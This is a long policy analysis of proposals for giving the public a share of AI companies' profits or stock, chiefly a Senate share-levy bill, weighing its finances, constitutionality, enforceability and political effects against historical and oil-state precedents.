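The scenario in the last row is plausible, since the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by nearly 80% between 2000 and 2002. The bill bases each payout on the fund's average value during the same year, so a crash would cut payments within months. Alaska uses a five-year average, which spreads the effect of a crash over several budgets.

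The fund would also need cash. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that the cash would come from the companies' dividends, but acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. Private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out a total of $700 billion to give the fund its $350 billion. That total is more than two and a half times Nvidia's current annual profit.

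The bill provides only that no payout shall require a sale, which seems to leave the commission free to sell shares, although Roll Call also reported that the fund could not sell them. Regular sales to cover the 5% payout would cut the fund's stake in each company from 50% to about 30% in ten years. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, the tax professor Avi-Yonah (2026) warns that a government relying on such sales could eventually have no revenue left. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that a fund could borrow against its shares. It would then keep its votes, but it would still owe the debt if share prices crashed.

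Nobody would have a right to the $1,000, even in a good year, because Congress would have to approve the spending. The bill authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund on direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment. Congress could shrink the personal payments, as Alaska's legislature has done.

A fund that owned half of each company would bear half of any fall in its value, although the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders states that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it could not lose money it had put in. But it could face a budget shortfall if it had come to depend on the fund's payouts, and a crash in AI shares would probably reduce its tax revenue at the same time.

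### What the levy would do to investment

Under the Sanders levy, whenever a covered company issued more shares, including shares for its staff, it would have to give the government an equal number for free. This could deter new investors, whereas a levy that investors believed would never be repeated would take money from existing shareholders without deterring new ones much.

Suppose a company is worth $200 billion after the first levy, with half belonging to the government and half to private owners. It sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre that is worth exactly what it cost, so the company is worth $210 billion. The government still owns half, or $105 billion, and the new investors own $10 billion. That leaves $95 billion for the original private owners, who have lost $5 billion on a project that broke even. They would avoid a loss only if the $10 billion data centre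 added at least $20 billion to the company's value.

The company could avoid this problem by borrowing or by spending its own profits, because the government would then bear half the cost of the data centre as well as get half the gain. Nvidia could easily do either, but a young company with no profits would have to rely on debt, which would make it more likely to fail. Congress could fix most of this by exempting shares that a company sells for cash at a fair price. The government's percentage stake would then shrink as companies raised money, though it would probably be worth more.

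Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their tax would reduce investment and slow AI development, but they expect the profits from AI to keep investors interested. They also consider the slowdown less serious than AI's existing harms. American Action Forum predicts that government directors would slow innovation and deprive customers of new products. Neither source estimates the size of the effect, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz call any forecast speculative.

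Sanders partly intends a slowdown, because he wants the public to be able to restrain AI companies. But Cameron points out that the shares would not be worth $7 trillion once the government had taken half of each company with the stated aim of slowing it down. Sanders can defend the levy as a way to slow AI or to fund ever larger payments, but slowing AI would make those payments harder to fund.

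Some of the fund's money would come from other plans to share AI profits. The OpenAI Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 13%, a loss of about $111 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. The shares that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away would also lose half their value. Those gifts could have gone anywhere in the world, but the bill directs the fund's payouts to people in the United States.

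### Whether companies could move abroad

Analysts warned that the levy would drive AI companies overseas, The Center Square reported. The bill tries to prevent this. If a foreign company took over an American AI company, it would generally still count as American if the old shareholders owned more than half of it. It would also count if its managers stayed mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income was there.

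These rules would make it hard for OpenAI to leave just by moving its legal address abroad. A company could still avoid them if the combined business had substantial operations in its new home country, or if it sold itself to a larger foreign company and moved its managers. That would be expensive for a firm with thousands of American staff and many American data centres. But the rules would take effect 90 days after the bill became law, and might not apply to a company that left before then.

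They would do little about companies that don't exist yet. Founders of a new AI company could set it up in London or Singapore from the start. The bill's definition of an AI company includes foreign ones, but Congress can't easily force a foreign company to create shares. It could, however, demand shares in return for access to American customers.

### Smaller levies and ordinary taxes

Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposes a yearly 2.5% levy, which would take the shares much more slowly. It would collect $350 billion of stock in its first year if applied to the $14 trillion of companies that the Sanders bill would cover, the same amount as the first payout Sanders promises. If the fund kept every share, it would need 28 years to own half of each company. Voters would have time to see how the levy affected investment and change the rate.

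A levy in shares also avoids most arguments about what a company is worth. A company with 1,000 shares hands over 25 new ones whether the shares are worth $1 or $1,000. The government would still need a valuation to decide which companies were large enough to owe the levy. Under the Sanders bill, it would also need one to calculate the payout from private companies. The Treasury could base that valuation on the latest sale price or an appraisal.

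Avi-Yonah describes another version, from the economist Dean Baker, in which the government replaces corporate income tax with a shareholding equal to the tax rate. At the current rate of 21%, a company with $100 of profit owes $21 in tax. A government with 21% of the shares would have a claim to the same $21. A company could no longer report large profits to shareholders and small ones to the tax office. But the government would lose a regular source of cash, because it would have to wait for dividends or sell shares.

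Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* argues for ordinary taxes instead, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centres' energy use. Others have suggested taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. The government could use the proceeds to buy AI shares at the market price, without forcing anyone to give them up.

Buying a meaningful stake this way would be slow. If data centres drew 50 gigawatts all year, a charge of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise $4.4 billion. At that rate, buying 5% of the companies, which are worth $14 trillion together, would take about 160 years at constant share prices. A profits tax could be faster, since an extra 10% on Nvidia's operating income alone would raise about $31 billion a year, enough to buy the same stake in 23 years. A government that started either tax today would still own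 very little if extreme profits arrived within a decade.

### Whether the levy is a tax that Congress may impose

The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. If the Sanders levy were a direct tax worth $7 trillion, a state with 1% of the population would have to supply $70 billion of it, even if it had no AI companies. No levy on a handful of companies could meet this requirement. The Sanders levy would therefore have to qualify as an income tax, which the Sixteenth Amendment exempts from this rule, or as an excise, which is a tax on an activity.

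Sanders calls the AI levy an excise on "systemically important AI activity". A useful precedent for him is *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911), in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on company profits as an excise on doing business as a corporation. A company would likewise owe the AI levy because of the business it does.

But the levy takes half of everything the company owns, no matter how much AI it sells above the threshold. That looks like a tax on property, which is probably a direct tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call the levy an excise in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. In their law article they were less sure, writing that it could count as an excise but that, in economic effect, "it is likely to be viewed as a property tax".

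In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld, by seven votes to two, a one-time tax on American shareholders for profits that their foreign companies had earned but not paid out. Bloomberg Government's *Revival of the Wealth Tax May Prompt Constitutional Challenges* notes that the Court did not decide whether Congress can tax gains on assets that the owner has not sold.

Four of the nine justices indicated that Congress can tax a gain as income only after it is "realized", for instance by selling the asset. Gamage and Brooks (2026), in *The Federal Taxing Power in Its New Constitutional Era*, think the recent cases have presumably revived that requirement and confirmed that income taxes rest on the power to impose excises. The excise point helps supporters of the levy a little, but the realization requirement makes it risky to defend the levy as an income tax, since AI shareholders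 would owe it without having sold anything.

### Whether it is a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that taking half a company's stock is obviously confiscation, whatever Congress calls it. Otherwise, it argues, the government could take over a house and call that a tax payable in land-use rights. If a court agreed, the government would owe the shareholders about what their shares were worth, so the $7 trillion fund would cost it about $7 trillion instead of nothing.

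That article came out before the bill, so it does not address Sanders's use of newly issued shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that issuing new shares confiscates nothing, because it only dilutes the shares people already own. Companies often dilute their shareholders, which is uncontroversial when they get a fair price for the new stock, but here they would get nothing. Someone who owns all 100 shares of a $100 company ends up with $50 whether the government takes 50 of those shares or receives 100 new ones. A court might accept the distinction between dilution and confiscation, but it would be a weak legal basis for a $7 trillion levy.

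The closest precedent is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To keep prices up, the government had required raisin producers to set aside part of their crop for it, 47% in one year, usually without payment. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking. The government could have limited how many raisins producers sold, but it couldn't take the raisins without paying for them.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz rely on an older case, *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells. In *Horne*, the court explained that wild oysters originally belonged to the state, which is not true of OpenAI's stock. Maryland's oyster packers could also pay in cash, whereas the Sanders bill allows payment only in new shares.

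Courts have also asked whether the government is demanding something interchangeable, like money, or a specific thing. Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider this the most serious obstacle. Shares of a listed company are close to cash because anyone can buy or sell them at a known price, but half the votes in OpenAI and a group of its board seats are not. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, wrote that the government would use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions. The Volokh Conspiracy treats this intent to exercise control as further evidence of a taking.

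Congress could improve its chances in court by setting the tax in dollars, keeping the rate low, applying it to large companies generally and letting them pay in cash or nonvoting stock. Altman's levy could meet those conditions fairly easily, although a court might still call it a direct tax on property. Those changes would remove most of the public control that Sanders wants.

Lawsuits can also transfer shares without a new tax. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy argues that it would be better for writers and artists to sue AI companies that used their work illegally than for the government to take the stock. In 2025 an American judge approved a settlement that gave people suing the facial-recognition company Clearview AI a 23% stake in it. Similar settlements could give shares to people whose work AI companies had used, but not to anyone else.

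### What happened when Sweden tried

In the 1970s Rudolf Meidner, an economist for Sweden's main trade union confederation, proposed that large companies issue new shares worth 20% of their profits every year to union-controlled funds. A company whose annual profit was 10% of its value would issue shares worth 2% of its value each year, and the funds would own half of it after 35 years.

The Social Democratic government adopted a much weaker plan, which began in 1984. It taxed part of companies' larger profits, added a small payroll charge, and gave the money to five regional funds. The funds bought existing shares on the stock exchange, so companies did not have to issue new ones. Each fund had to stay below 8% of the votes in any listed company. Business owners still opposed the plan, and tens of thousands of people marched against it in Stockholm.

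The funds never held more than a few percent of the Swedish stock market. A centre-right coalition led by Carl Bildt promised to abolish them, won the 1991 election and began winding them up the next year. Much of the money went to research foundations and venture capital companies, and the businesses that had paid the tax did not get it back.

Bildt needed only a majority in parliament to do this. A later Congress could also abolish Sanders's fund with an ordinary law, and would then have up to $7 trillion of stock to sell or give away.

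## Does a share of the money give the public any power?

Most plans for sharing AI profits would give the public money but little or no say in how companies build and use AI. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the windfall clause shares profits but "does not distribute control" of the technology. If a firm paid in stock, they would make it nonvoting, partly to avoid legal problems. They want people to have a say in how the money is spent, perhaps by electing some managers of the body that distributes it or suing those who misuse it. Neither right would let people stop the firm from releasing a dangerous model.

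Control can also come without money. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the company's directors, but has no claim on its profits.

### Why a government might stop listening

The main worry about income without control is that people would come to depend on whoever pays it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and economies serve people largely because they need them. Elections are the visible part of this dependence, but states also need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and that need has encouraged them to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces loyal, because they can refuse to fire on a crowd.

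If AI does most of the work, a government can fund itself from AI profits instead of taxes on wages, and use AI systems for much of its policing and administration. Citizens could still vote, but the government would lose less by ignoring them or rolling back their rights. In the milder version of this, which Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment", people might be richer than they are today, thanks to shares or a basic income, but have less and less influence over the economy and the state.

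A public AI fund could weaken the public's power over the government. At present citizens mostly fund the government, which gives them something to withhold. A government that lived on income from its AI shares would be paying its citizens instead of relying on their taxes.

The argument depends on AI replacing nearly all human work, including that of soldiers and officials. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If the state still needs people for even a few essential jobs, those people keep some leverage.

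### The evidence from oil states

Governments that rely on oil revenue are the closest thing to a test of whether a share of the money gives the public power. Political scientists call them rentier states because much of their income comes from resource rents (what a resource earns beyond the cost of producing it) rather than from taxing their citizens.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy and measuring its reliance on oil by its fuel exports as a share of the economy. Countries that relied more on oil tended to be less democratic five years later, after accounting for other influences, including income, religion and how democratic they already were. For a country as reliant as Kuwait or Nigeria, the estimated loss was about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, which fits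 the theory, since farming employs more people and sends less money to the state.

Ross suggests that oil money lets a government tax people lightly and buy their support, so they demand less say in government. It can also pay for larger security forces. Both explanations would apply to AI profits. He also suggests that growth based on oil doesn't bring the social changes that usually promote democracy.

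But some other difference between oil-rich countries and the rest might explain the gap. Ross reports in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country with itself over time. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo applied that method to data going back to 1800 and found no sign that oil held back democracy. They also followed 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that 45 had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

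Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but after 1980 the other countries did so more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo did not compare their 53 countries with countries that had no oil, which had moved further towards democracy.

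Later work mostly supports a harmful effect. Lall corrected for gaps in the data and agreed with Andersen and Ross. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled the results of earlier studies and found a negative relationship between oil and democracy that varied by region. But O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy.

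If Andersen and Ross are right that oil became a problem for democracy when governments started to collect the profits, it matters a great deal who receives AI profits first. A share levy would give those profits to the government, whereas a Windfall Trust or shares in people's own accounts would bypass it.

However, their finding is about dictatorships that fail to become democracies, not democracies that collapse. Norway remained one of the most democratic countries in the world after finding oil, apparently because it was already a stable democracy with capable officials. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries with similar ones that had no oil boom. In most cases oil harmed democracy in the long run, but it did not do so in countries that were already highly democratic. Some of the studies listed in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development* suggest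 that resource wealth stabilises whatever kind of government a country already has.

This is encouraging for the United States and Europe, but Norway's government has always needed its people. The fund pays for only about 27% of the central government's budget, and Norwegians still work, pay tax and staff the army. Even the harshest oil dictatorship needs human guards, so no country has yet shown what happens when a government can manage without its people.

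Oil wealth also doesn't determine how much ordinary people receive. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. If so, Omanis received a share of the money because they already had some power over their ruler. AI surveillance and policing could take that kind of power away.

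### Income as a source of independence

A dependable income can make people politically stronger. Someone who would lose their home if they lost their job has good reason not to criticise their employer, or a politician their employer supports. Another income makes it easier for them to campaign, and to boycott, strike and donate, which Kulveit and colleagues list among the ways people steer an economy. A payment to everyone also creates a large group of voters who will defend it, as Alaska's larger dividends in election years suggest.

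A share of the money can give the public some power, but only if the income is large enough to live on and hard for the payer to withdraw. A government that pays every resident the same amount can't easily punish one critic, though it can cut everyone's payment. Shares in a person's own name are safer, since the owner can eventually sell them and put the money elsewhere.

The sums under discussion are much too small to live on. In *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Sebastian Mallaby estimated that 5% of the country's 12 largest AI companies, counting Apple, would give each American child a single payment of just under $20,000. He thought this was nowhere near enough for someone whose career AI had damaged. American workers receive around 60% of national income, or $18 trillion if the economy produces $30 trillion a year.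 The $1,000 a year that Senator Sanders promises would replace about 2% of that.

### What votes would add

Voting shares, unlike a dividend, could give the public some control. The amount of control would depend on the size of the public's holding and on who owns the rest of the shares.

With 5% of the votes, a government could propose resolutions and try to persuade other shareholders, which sometimes works. In 2021 the investment fund Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with only about 0.02% of the shares, because large investors backed its candidates. Persuasion would not work at a company whose founders control the votes. At Anthropic, a shareholder with 5% would lose nearly any vote if the co-founders jointly opposed its position.

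With half of the shareholder votes, the government could block anything that needs a majority, such as a merger. Because some private shareholders never vote, half would often be enough to win as well. Senator Sanders also wants the government to have as many directors as the private owners. Those directors could stop a plan that came before the board, but they couldn't dismiss the chief executive without winning over at least one director from the other side. Executives also make many decisions without asking the board, so to control the release of new models, the government would need a rule requiring the board to approve each one.

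A veto can be more useful than either holding, and it doesn't require a claim on profits. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a "golden share" that lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. OpenAI's nonprofit has a committee that can stop the release of a model, and that power doesn't depend on the size of the nonprofit's stake. But a veto holder can only block decisions, and can't make a company spend more on safety or lower its prices.

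Governments can also get a veto by passing a law. The US government held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without owning any of the company. Axios reported that Sam Altman, who is offering the shares, wrote in the Financial Times that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". A board seat mostly adds information and timing. A director can see test results before the public does and object to a plan that no law covers.

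Under the Sanders bill, the fund's commissioners would cast these votes, not the public. A president who wanted models released faster could look for commissioners who agreed.

The fund could instead let citizens cast its votes, but most might not do so. Suppose the public owns 50 of a company's 100 votes and 30% of citizens take part. They cast 15 votes, while the private owners can cast all 50 of theirs. A trustee could prevent this by casting all 50 public votes in proportion to how the participating citizens voted. If they split 60 to 40, the trustee casts 30 votes for and 20 against, so a clear majority produces a net margin of only ten votes. Casting all 50 with the majority would give the public much more weight but ignore everyone who disagreed.

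### When the regulator is also an owner

A government that owns shares in AI companies makes money when they do well, even if they do well because it regulates them lightly. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, argue that such ownership would make corporate influence over the government more likely. If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of the public's stake would double too. They expect the people running the fund to support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor.

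Something like this may already have happened at Intel. After the government took its stake, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly called the heads of other technology companies and urged them to consider Intel for their chips. Mallaby, who described the calls on the CFR podcast, thinks Altman is hoping for similar help.

The government's claim on AI profits also depends on the size of its stake. It already takes 21% in tax. Owning half of the shares would raise its claim to about 60%, while a 5% stake would raise it to only about 25%.

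A government stake could still distort competition. Corporate tax brings in much the same amount whether a customer chooses OpenAI or Google, but a government that owned a stake only in OpenAI would gain if customers chose OpenAI over its rivals. If all the leading companies gave up the same share, the government would have less reason to favour one of them, but it could still gain by protecting them all from start-ups.

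A 50% stake would create a much larger conflict. A safety rule that reduced the companies' value by a tenth would cost Senator Sanders's $7 trillion fund $700 billion, and the yearly payment would fall by about $100 per person. The government would also have to deal with any disaster an unsafe model caused, which gives it a reason for caution that ordinary investors lack. But a strict rule would lower the share price at once, while the disaster might never happen.

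Having independent trustees manage the shares could reduce the conflict. The CFR fellow Jonathan Hillman suggested a fund "somewhat insulated from politics", but added that this might be too much to ask. Trustees could stop a minister from giving orders to a company, but the finance ministry would still want the money. A duty to earn the best return might also make trustees worse guardians of the public interest, which Nathan Sanders and Schneier say has happened at American public pension funds. Norway's central bank manages the country's fund independently, yet parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions when they threatened its technology shares.

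Nonvoting shares would keep politicians from running the companies, but the government would still profit from weak rules. Giving the votes to citizens wouldn't remove this conflict of interest, because citizens who receive a dividend also lose money when a rule cuts profits. Diversifying the fund, as Norway does, would reduce the conflict more, but the public would give up its votes.

### A tax and a public AI model instead

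Nathan Sanders and Schneier do not oppose a public fund outright, but they would pursue its two aims separately. They would raise the money by taxing data centres' energy use or AI tokens. To influence how AI develops, they would have governments build an "AI Public Option", a set of models that public institutions develop and run under democratic control. Private companies could still operate, but they would have to match or beat the public models to win customers. The idea comes from proposals for a public health insurance plan that would compete with private ones.

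Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss public researchers built with appropriately licensed data and publicly owned supercomputers. They concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on performance, but rate it far ahead on transparency and compliance with European rules.

The tax half of this plan avoids less of the conflict than they suggest. They cite Norway, where they say the government's dependence on oil companies has held back action on climate change. But taxes supplied 57% of Norway's oil income in 2025, so the government would depend heavily on the industry even if it owned no part of it. A government that taxed data centres' electricity use would likewise earn more when that use rose. Kulveit and colleagues worry about states that depend on taxes from AI as well as states that own it.

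The public model is the more original half, but its main difficulty is cost. A one-cent charge on data centres' electricity might raise $4.4 billion a year. At that rate, it would take 57 years to pay for the $250 billion of computing that OpenAI agreed to buy from Microsoft. A public model would therefore probably stay well behind the best private ones, and customers who wanted the best would have little reason to switch.

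A government's own model could still be good enough for many schools, hospitals and government offices. A government that could run those services on its own model could restrict a company's products without shutting the services down. Neither a dividend nor a 5% stake would give it that option.

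## Which arrangements would hold against a dominant firm?

A dominant firm would find it hardest to escape a claim based on shares that outsiders already own, and easiest to escape a pledge. A windfall contract, a yearly tax and a one-time share levy fall in between, and how well they would hold depends largely on whether someone collects before the firm becomes too strong to be made to pay.

The firm in the 2060 example would earn $5 trillion in profit, nearly as much as the US federal government collected in 2025. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the rule of law might not hold against such a firm. Their partial remedies include a stake in the firm for the distributor, courts with a wide reach, and equal access to AI in litigation. They add that paying out a windfall would itself make the firm a little less powerful.

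### When a firm would pay

A firm that cares only about money will pay if the expected penalty for refusing, plus the value of continued cooperation, exceeds what it owes. The expected penalty is what the firm would lose if someone forced it to pay, multiplied by the chance of that happening. The value of cooperation is what the firm would lose in sales, licences and staff by refusing, even if nobody collected the debt.

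Suppose the firm owes $488 billion this year. If it refuses and loses in court, it must pay the debt plus a 50% penalty, or $732 billion altogether. Refusing also costs it $50 billion in lost cooperation. (The penalty and the $50 billion are invented.)

| Chance of enforcement | Expected penalty | Lost cooperation | Total cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $659 billion | $50 billion | $709 billion | Pay |
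| 50% | $366 billion | $50 billion | $416 billion | Refuse |
| 10% | $73 billion | $50 billion | $123 billion | Refuse |

The firm pays only if the chance of enforcement is at least 60%. A firm with power over legislators could raise that threshold. If legislators abolished the 50% penalty, so that a firm that lost in court owed only the original debt, the threshold would rise to about 90%. If they cancelled the debt, the firm would lose only the $50 billion in cooperation by not paying.

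A firm with power over the courts could lower the chance of enforcement. Lowering it from 90% to 10% would cut the cost of refusing to $123 billion, $365 billion less than the debt. The firm would therefore gain by spending up to $365 billion a year on lawyers, lobbying and bribes. By comparison, companies and other groups spent about $4.4 billion on lobbying the US federal government in 2024.

The firm may not need to corrupt anyone if it can delay payment. The former shareholders of Auris Health waited nearly seven years for their final ruling against Johnson & Johnson. For a firm that discounts future costs at 10% a year, paying $732 billion in seven years is equivalent to paying $376 billion now. Lost cooperation would raise the total cost of refusing to $426 billion, but the firm would still refuse, even if it was certain to lose. A windfall contract should therefore charge interest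 on late payments at a rate at least as high as the firm's cost of raising money.

### What the 2020 remedies would change

Letting the distributor sue in several countries could raise the chance of enforcement. If the distributor had a 30% chance of winning in each of three countries, it would have a 66% chance of winning in at least one, which is just enough to make the firm pay. But this assumes the three results are independent, and a firm that can pressure one government can probably pressure others. The winning court would also need $732 billion of the firm's assets within its reach. If the firm kept only $100 billion in each country, it would risk far less by refusing.

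Access to AI as good as the firm's own would help the distributor in litigation if the firm provided it honestly. But a firm willing to break its promise to pay could also break its promise to share its AI, or hand over a weaker version. The distributor could use a rival company's model instead, unless the firm had become dominant because no rival's model was as good.

A stake in the firm is the most promising of these remedies because it gives the distributor property before any dispute begins.

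### How each arrangement would fare

| Arrangement | Who enforces it | Main levers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Staff, customers and politicians | Labour, sales and permits | The firm stops needing them |
| Windfall contract | The distributor, through the courts | Bank accounts and property | The firm delays, hides assets or controls the courts |
| Shares that outsiders hold | Shareholders, through the courts | The share register | Insiders divert the profits |
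| Yearly tax | The tax authority | Bank accounts, data centres, chips, electricity and market access | Legislators repeal it, or the country cannot do without the firm |
| One-time share levy | The legislature and courts | The share register | A court strikes it down, or the firm leaves first |

A pledge cannot be enforced, so only the value of cooperation gives the firm a reason to keep it. In the example, the firm would keep a promise to give away up to $50 billion a year, or 1% of its profit. Google promised its foundation about the same share in 2004, so Google's record is weak evidence of whether a company would keep a promise to give away half of its profits. The $50 billion limit would also fall if AI systems replaced the researchers who might otherwise resign in protest. OpenAI's staff and customers did not prevent it from dropping its cap on investors' profits.

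A windfall contract lets the distributor ask a court to freeze the firm's bank accounts. Banks usually obey such orders because they need their licences, so the distributor does not need the firm's cooperation. To make enforcement more reliable, the contract could require the firm to deposit securities with independent custodians in several countries as its profits rose. If the firm missed a payment, the custodians would hand over the securities to the distributor, and the firm would have to sue to get them back. The deposits would tie up a great deal of money. A firm that saw a windfall coming might refuse to make them, so they would have to begin while the sums were small.

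Ordinary shares would give an outsider a protection that a debt would not, because the firm could not skip the outsider's dividend without skipping everyone else's. The 2060 firm would have about $3.95 trillion of profit left after 21% tax, so the outsider would need 12.4% of its shares to have a claim to $488 billion. To withhold that $488 billion, the firm would also have to withhold about $3.46 trillion from its other shareholders, including its founders and large pension funds, who would then have their own reasons to sue or replace the board.

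One argument against giving the public a special class of stock is that a firm can more easily neglect a class that only one owner holds. A special class can, however, be easier to defend in court. Ordinary shares also carry risks, because founders who control the votes could pay themselves enormous salaries or move the AI to a company they own privately. But they would then be taking money from thousands of investors as well as from the public. They also couldn't just delete the public's shares, because outside firms generally keep the records of who owns a listed company.

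A tax authority has more ways to force payment than a distributor does. Besides freezing bank accounts, a government can shut data centres, cut off their electricity, block deliveries of chips or ban the firm's products. If a country provided 30% of the firm's $5 trillion profit, losing that market would cost the firm $1.5 trillion, about three times a tax bill of $488 billion. The firm would pay if it thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that the country would carry out the threat. A country that provided 1% of the profit could threaten a loss of only $50 billion, so at the same odds it could collect about $16 billion.

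Physical controls are less flexible. Turning off a data centre stops the profits the government wants to tax, and the firm may have others abroad or generate its own electricity. Chip supplies are easier to control because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Taiwan and the Netherlands therefore have some power over AI firms elsewhere. But blocking deliveries would stop a firm's growth long before it stopped its profits if the firm already had millions of chips, because it could keep working for years without new ones.

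A yearly tax also has to remain in force and be collected every year. The firm can pay while it is weak, then refuse to pay or win a repeal once it is strong.

A one-time share levy has to be enforced only once. Under Senator Sanders's bill, OpenAI's owners would lose half of an $852 billion company, or $426 billion. If OpenAI failed to hand over the shares, the bill's penalty would apparently raise the loss to 60%, or $511 billion. Leaving aside any willingness to cooperate, OpenAI would comply if it thought the chance of enforcement was above 83%. The US government could almost certainly enforce such a levy against OpenAI today if the courts upheld it, though it is doubtful that they would. It might not be able to enforce one against a company that earned as much as the government did. Once the government had the shares, they would have the same protections and weaknesses as any other shares.

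### What the US government made Anthropic do

Governments can still compel AI companies to give up valuable business. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Tom's Hardware described these as the first American export controls on an AI model rather than on hardware.

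The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and applied even to its foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same software flaws, but it obeyed that day. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

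The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic had agreed to detect and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Some of its commitments extended earlier work. Anthropic also promised government researchers "a significant compute allocation", meaning the use of its computers. The government could presumably have asked for money instead, as it did with the chipmakers that wanted to sell to China.

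The threat also seems to have influenced other companies. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI had certainly taken note of what happened to Anthropic.

Export controls work partly because anyone who deliberately violates them can go to prison for up to 20 years. A firm with $5 trillion in profit could easily pay a fine, but its chief executive would have to serve a prison sentence personally. Tax laws often carry prison sentences too, but contracts cannot impose them.

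This is good evidence about AI companies in 2026 but weaker evidence about a dominant one. When Anthropic turned off its best models, customers could still use its older models or those of its competitors, so the order did the country limited harm. Even so, the government restored some access early, letting selected American organisations use Mythos again on June 26. Anthropic had offered that model to trusted partners for defending against cyberattacks. If a country relied on one firm's AI for its power grid and its army, the government would find it much harder to turn that AI off.

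A distributor owed money under a windfall contract also could not order the Commerce Department to restrict a firm that had broken the contract. The department has broad discretion over when to act. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that in October the government had still not published its framework for reviewing new models.

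Turning off a model also requires that it run on computers the company controls. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can run a copy. Developers then lose control of the model, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A government could not recall those copies by threatening the developer, although a company that gives away its best model is also less likely to earn a windfall from it.

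### What the East India Company paid

The East India Company is a useful comparison because it was a private firm with its own army, and it owed money to both a stronger party and a weaker one. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, a rich province of his empire. Robert Clive, a Company commander, had told the British politician William Pitt that its conquests could bring in £2 million a year. When Pitt became prime minister, Britain had a national debt of £140 million, and he wanted to tax the profits from those conquests, according to *The East India Company and Parliament’s “Fateful Decision” of 1767* (2019).

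In 1767 the East India Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, a fifth of what Clive had predicted. Britain could make the Company pay, despite its army in India, because it needed a royal charter to trade and had its headquarters and sold its goods in London.

The payments failed because the Company did not have the profits everyone expected. *From Ledger to Budget* (Mann, 2002) puts the estimated surplus from Bengal at £1.5 million a year, but military spending had outrun revenue. In 1767 the Company's debts in Britain and India already added up to a deficit of over £5.2 million. Its accounts were so incomplete that its directors in London often could not reconstruct its finances in India.

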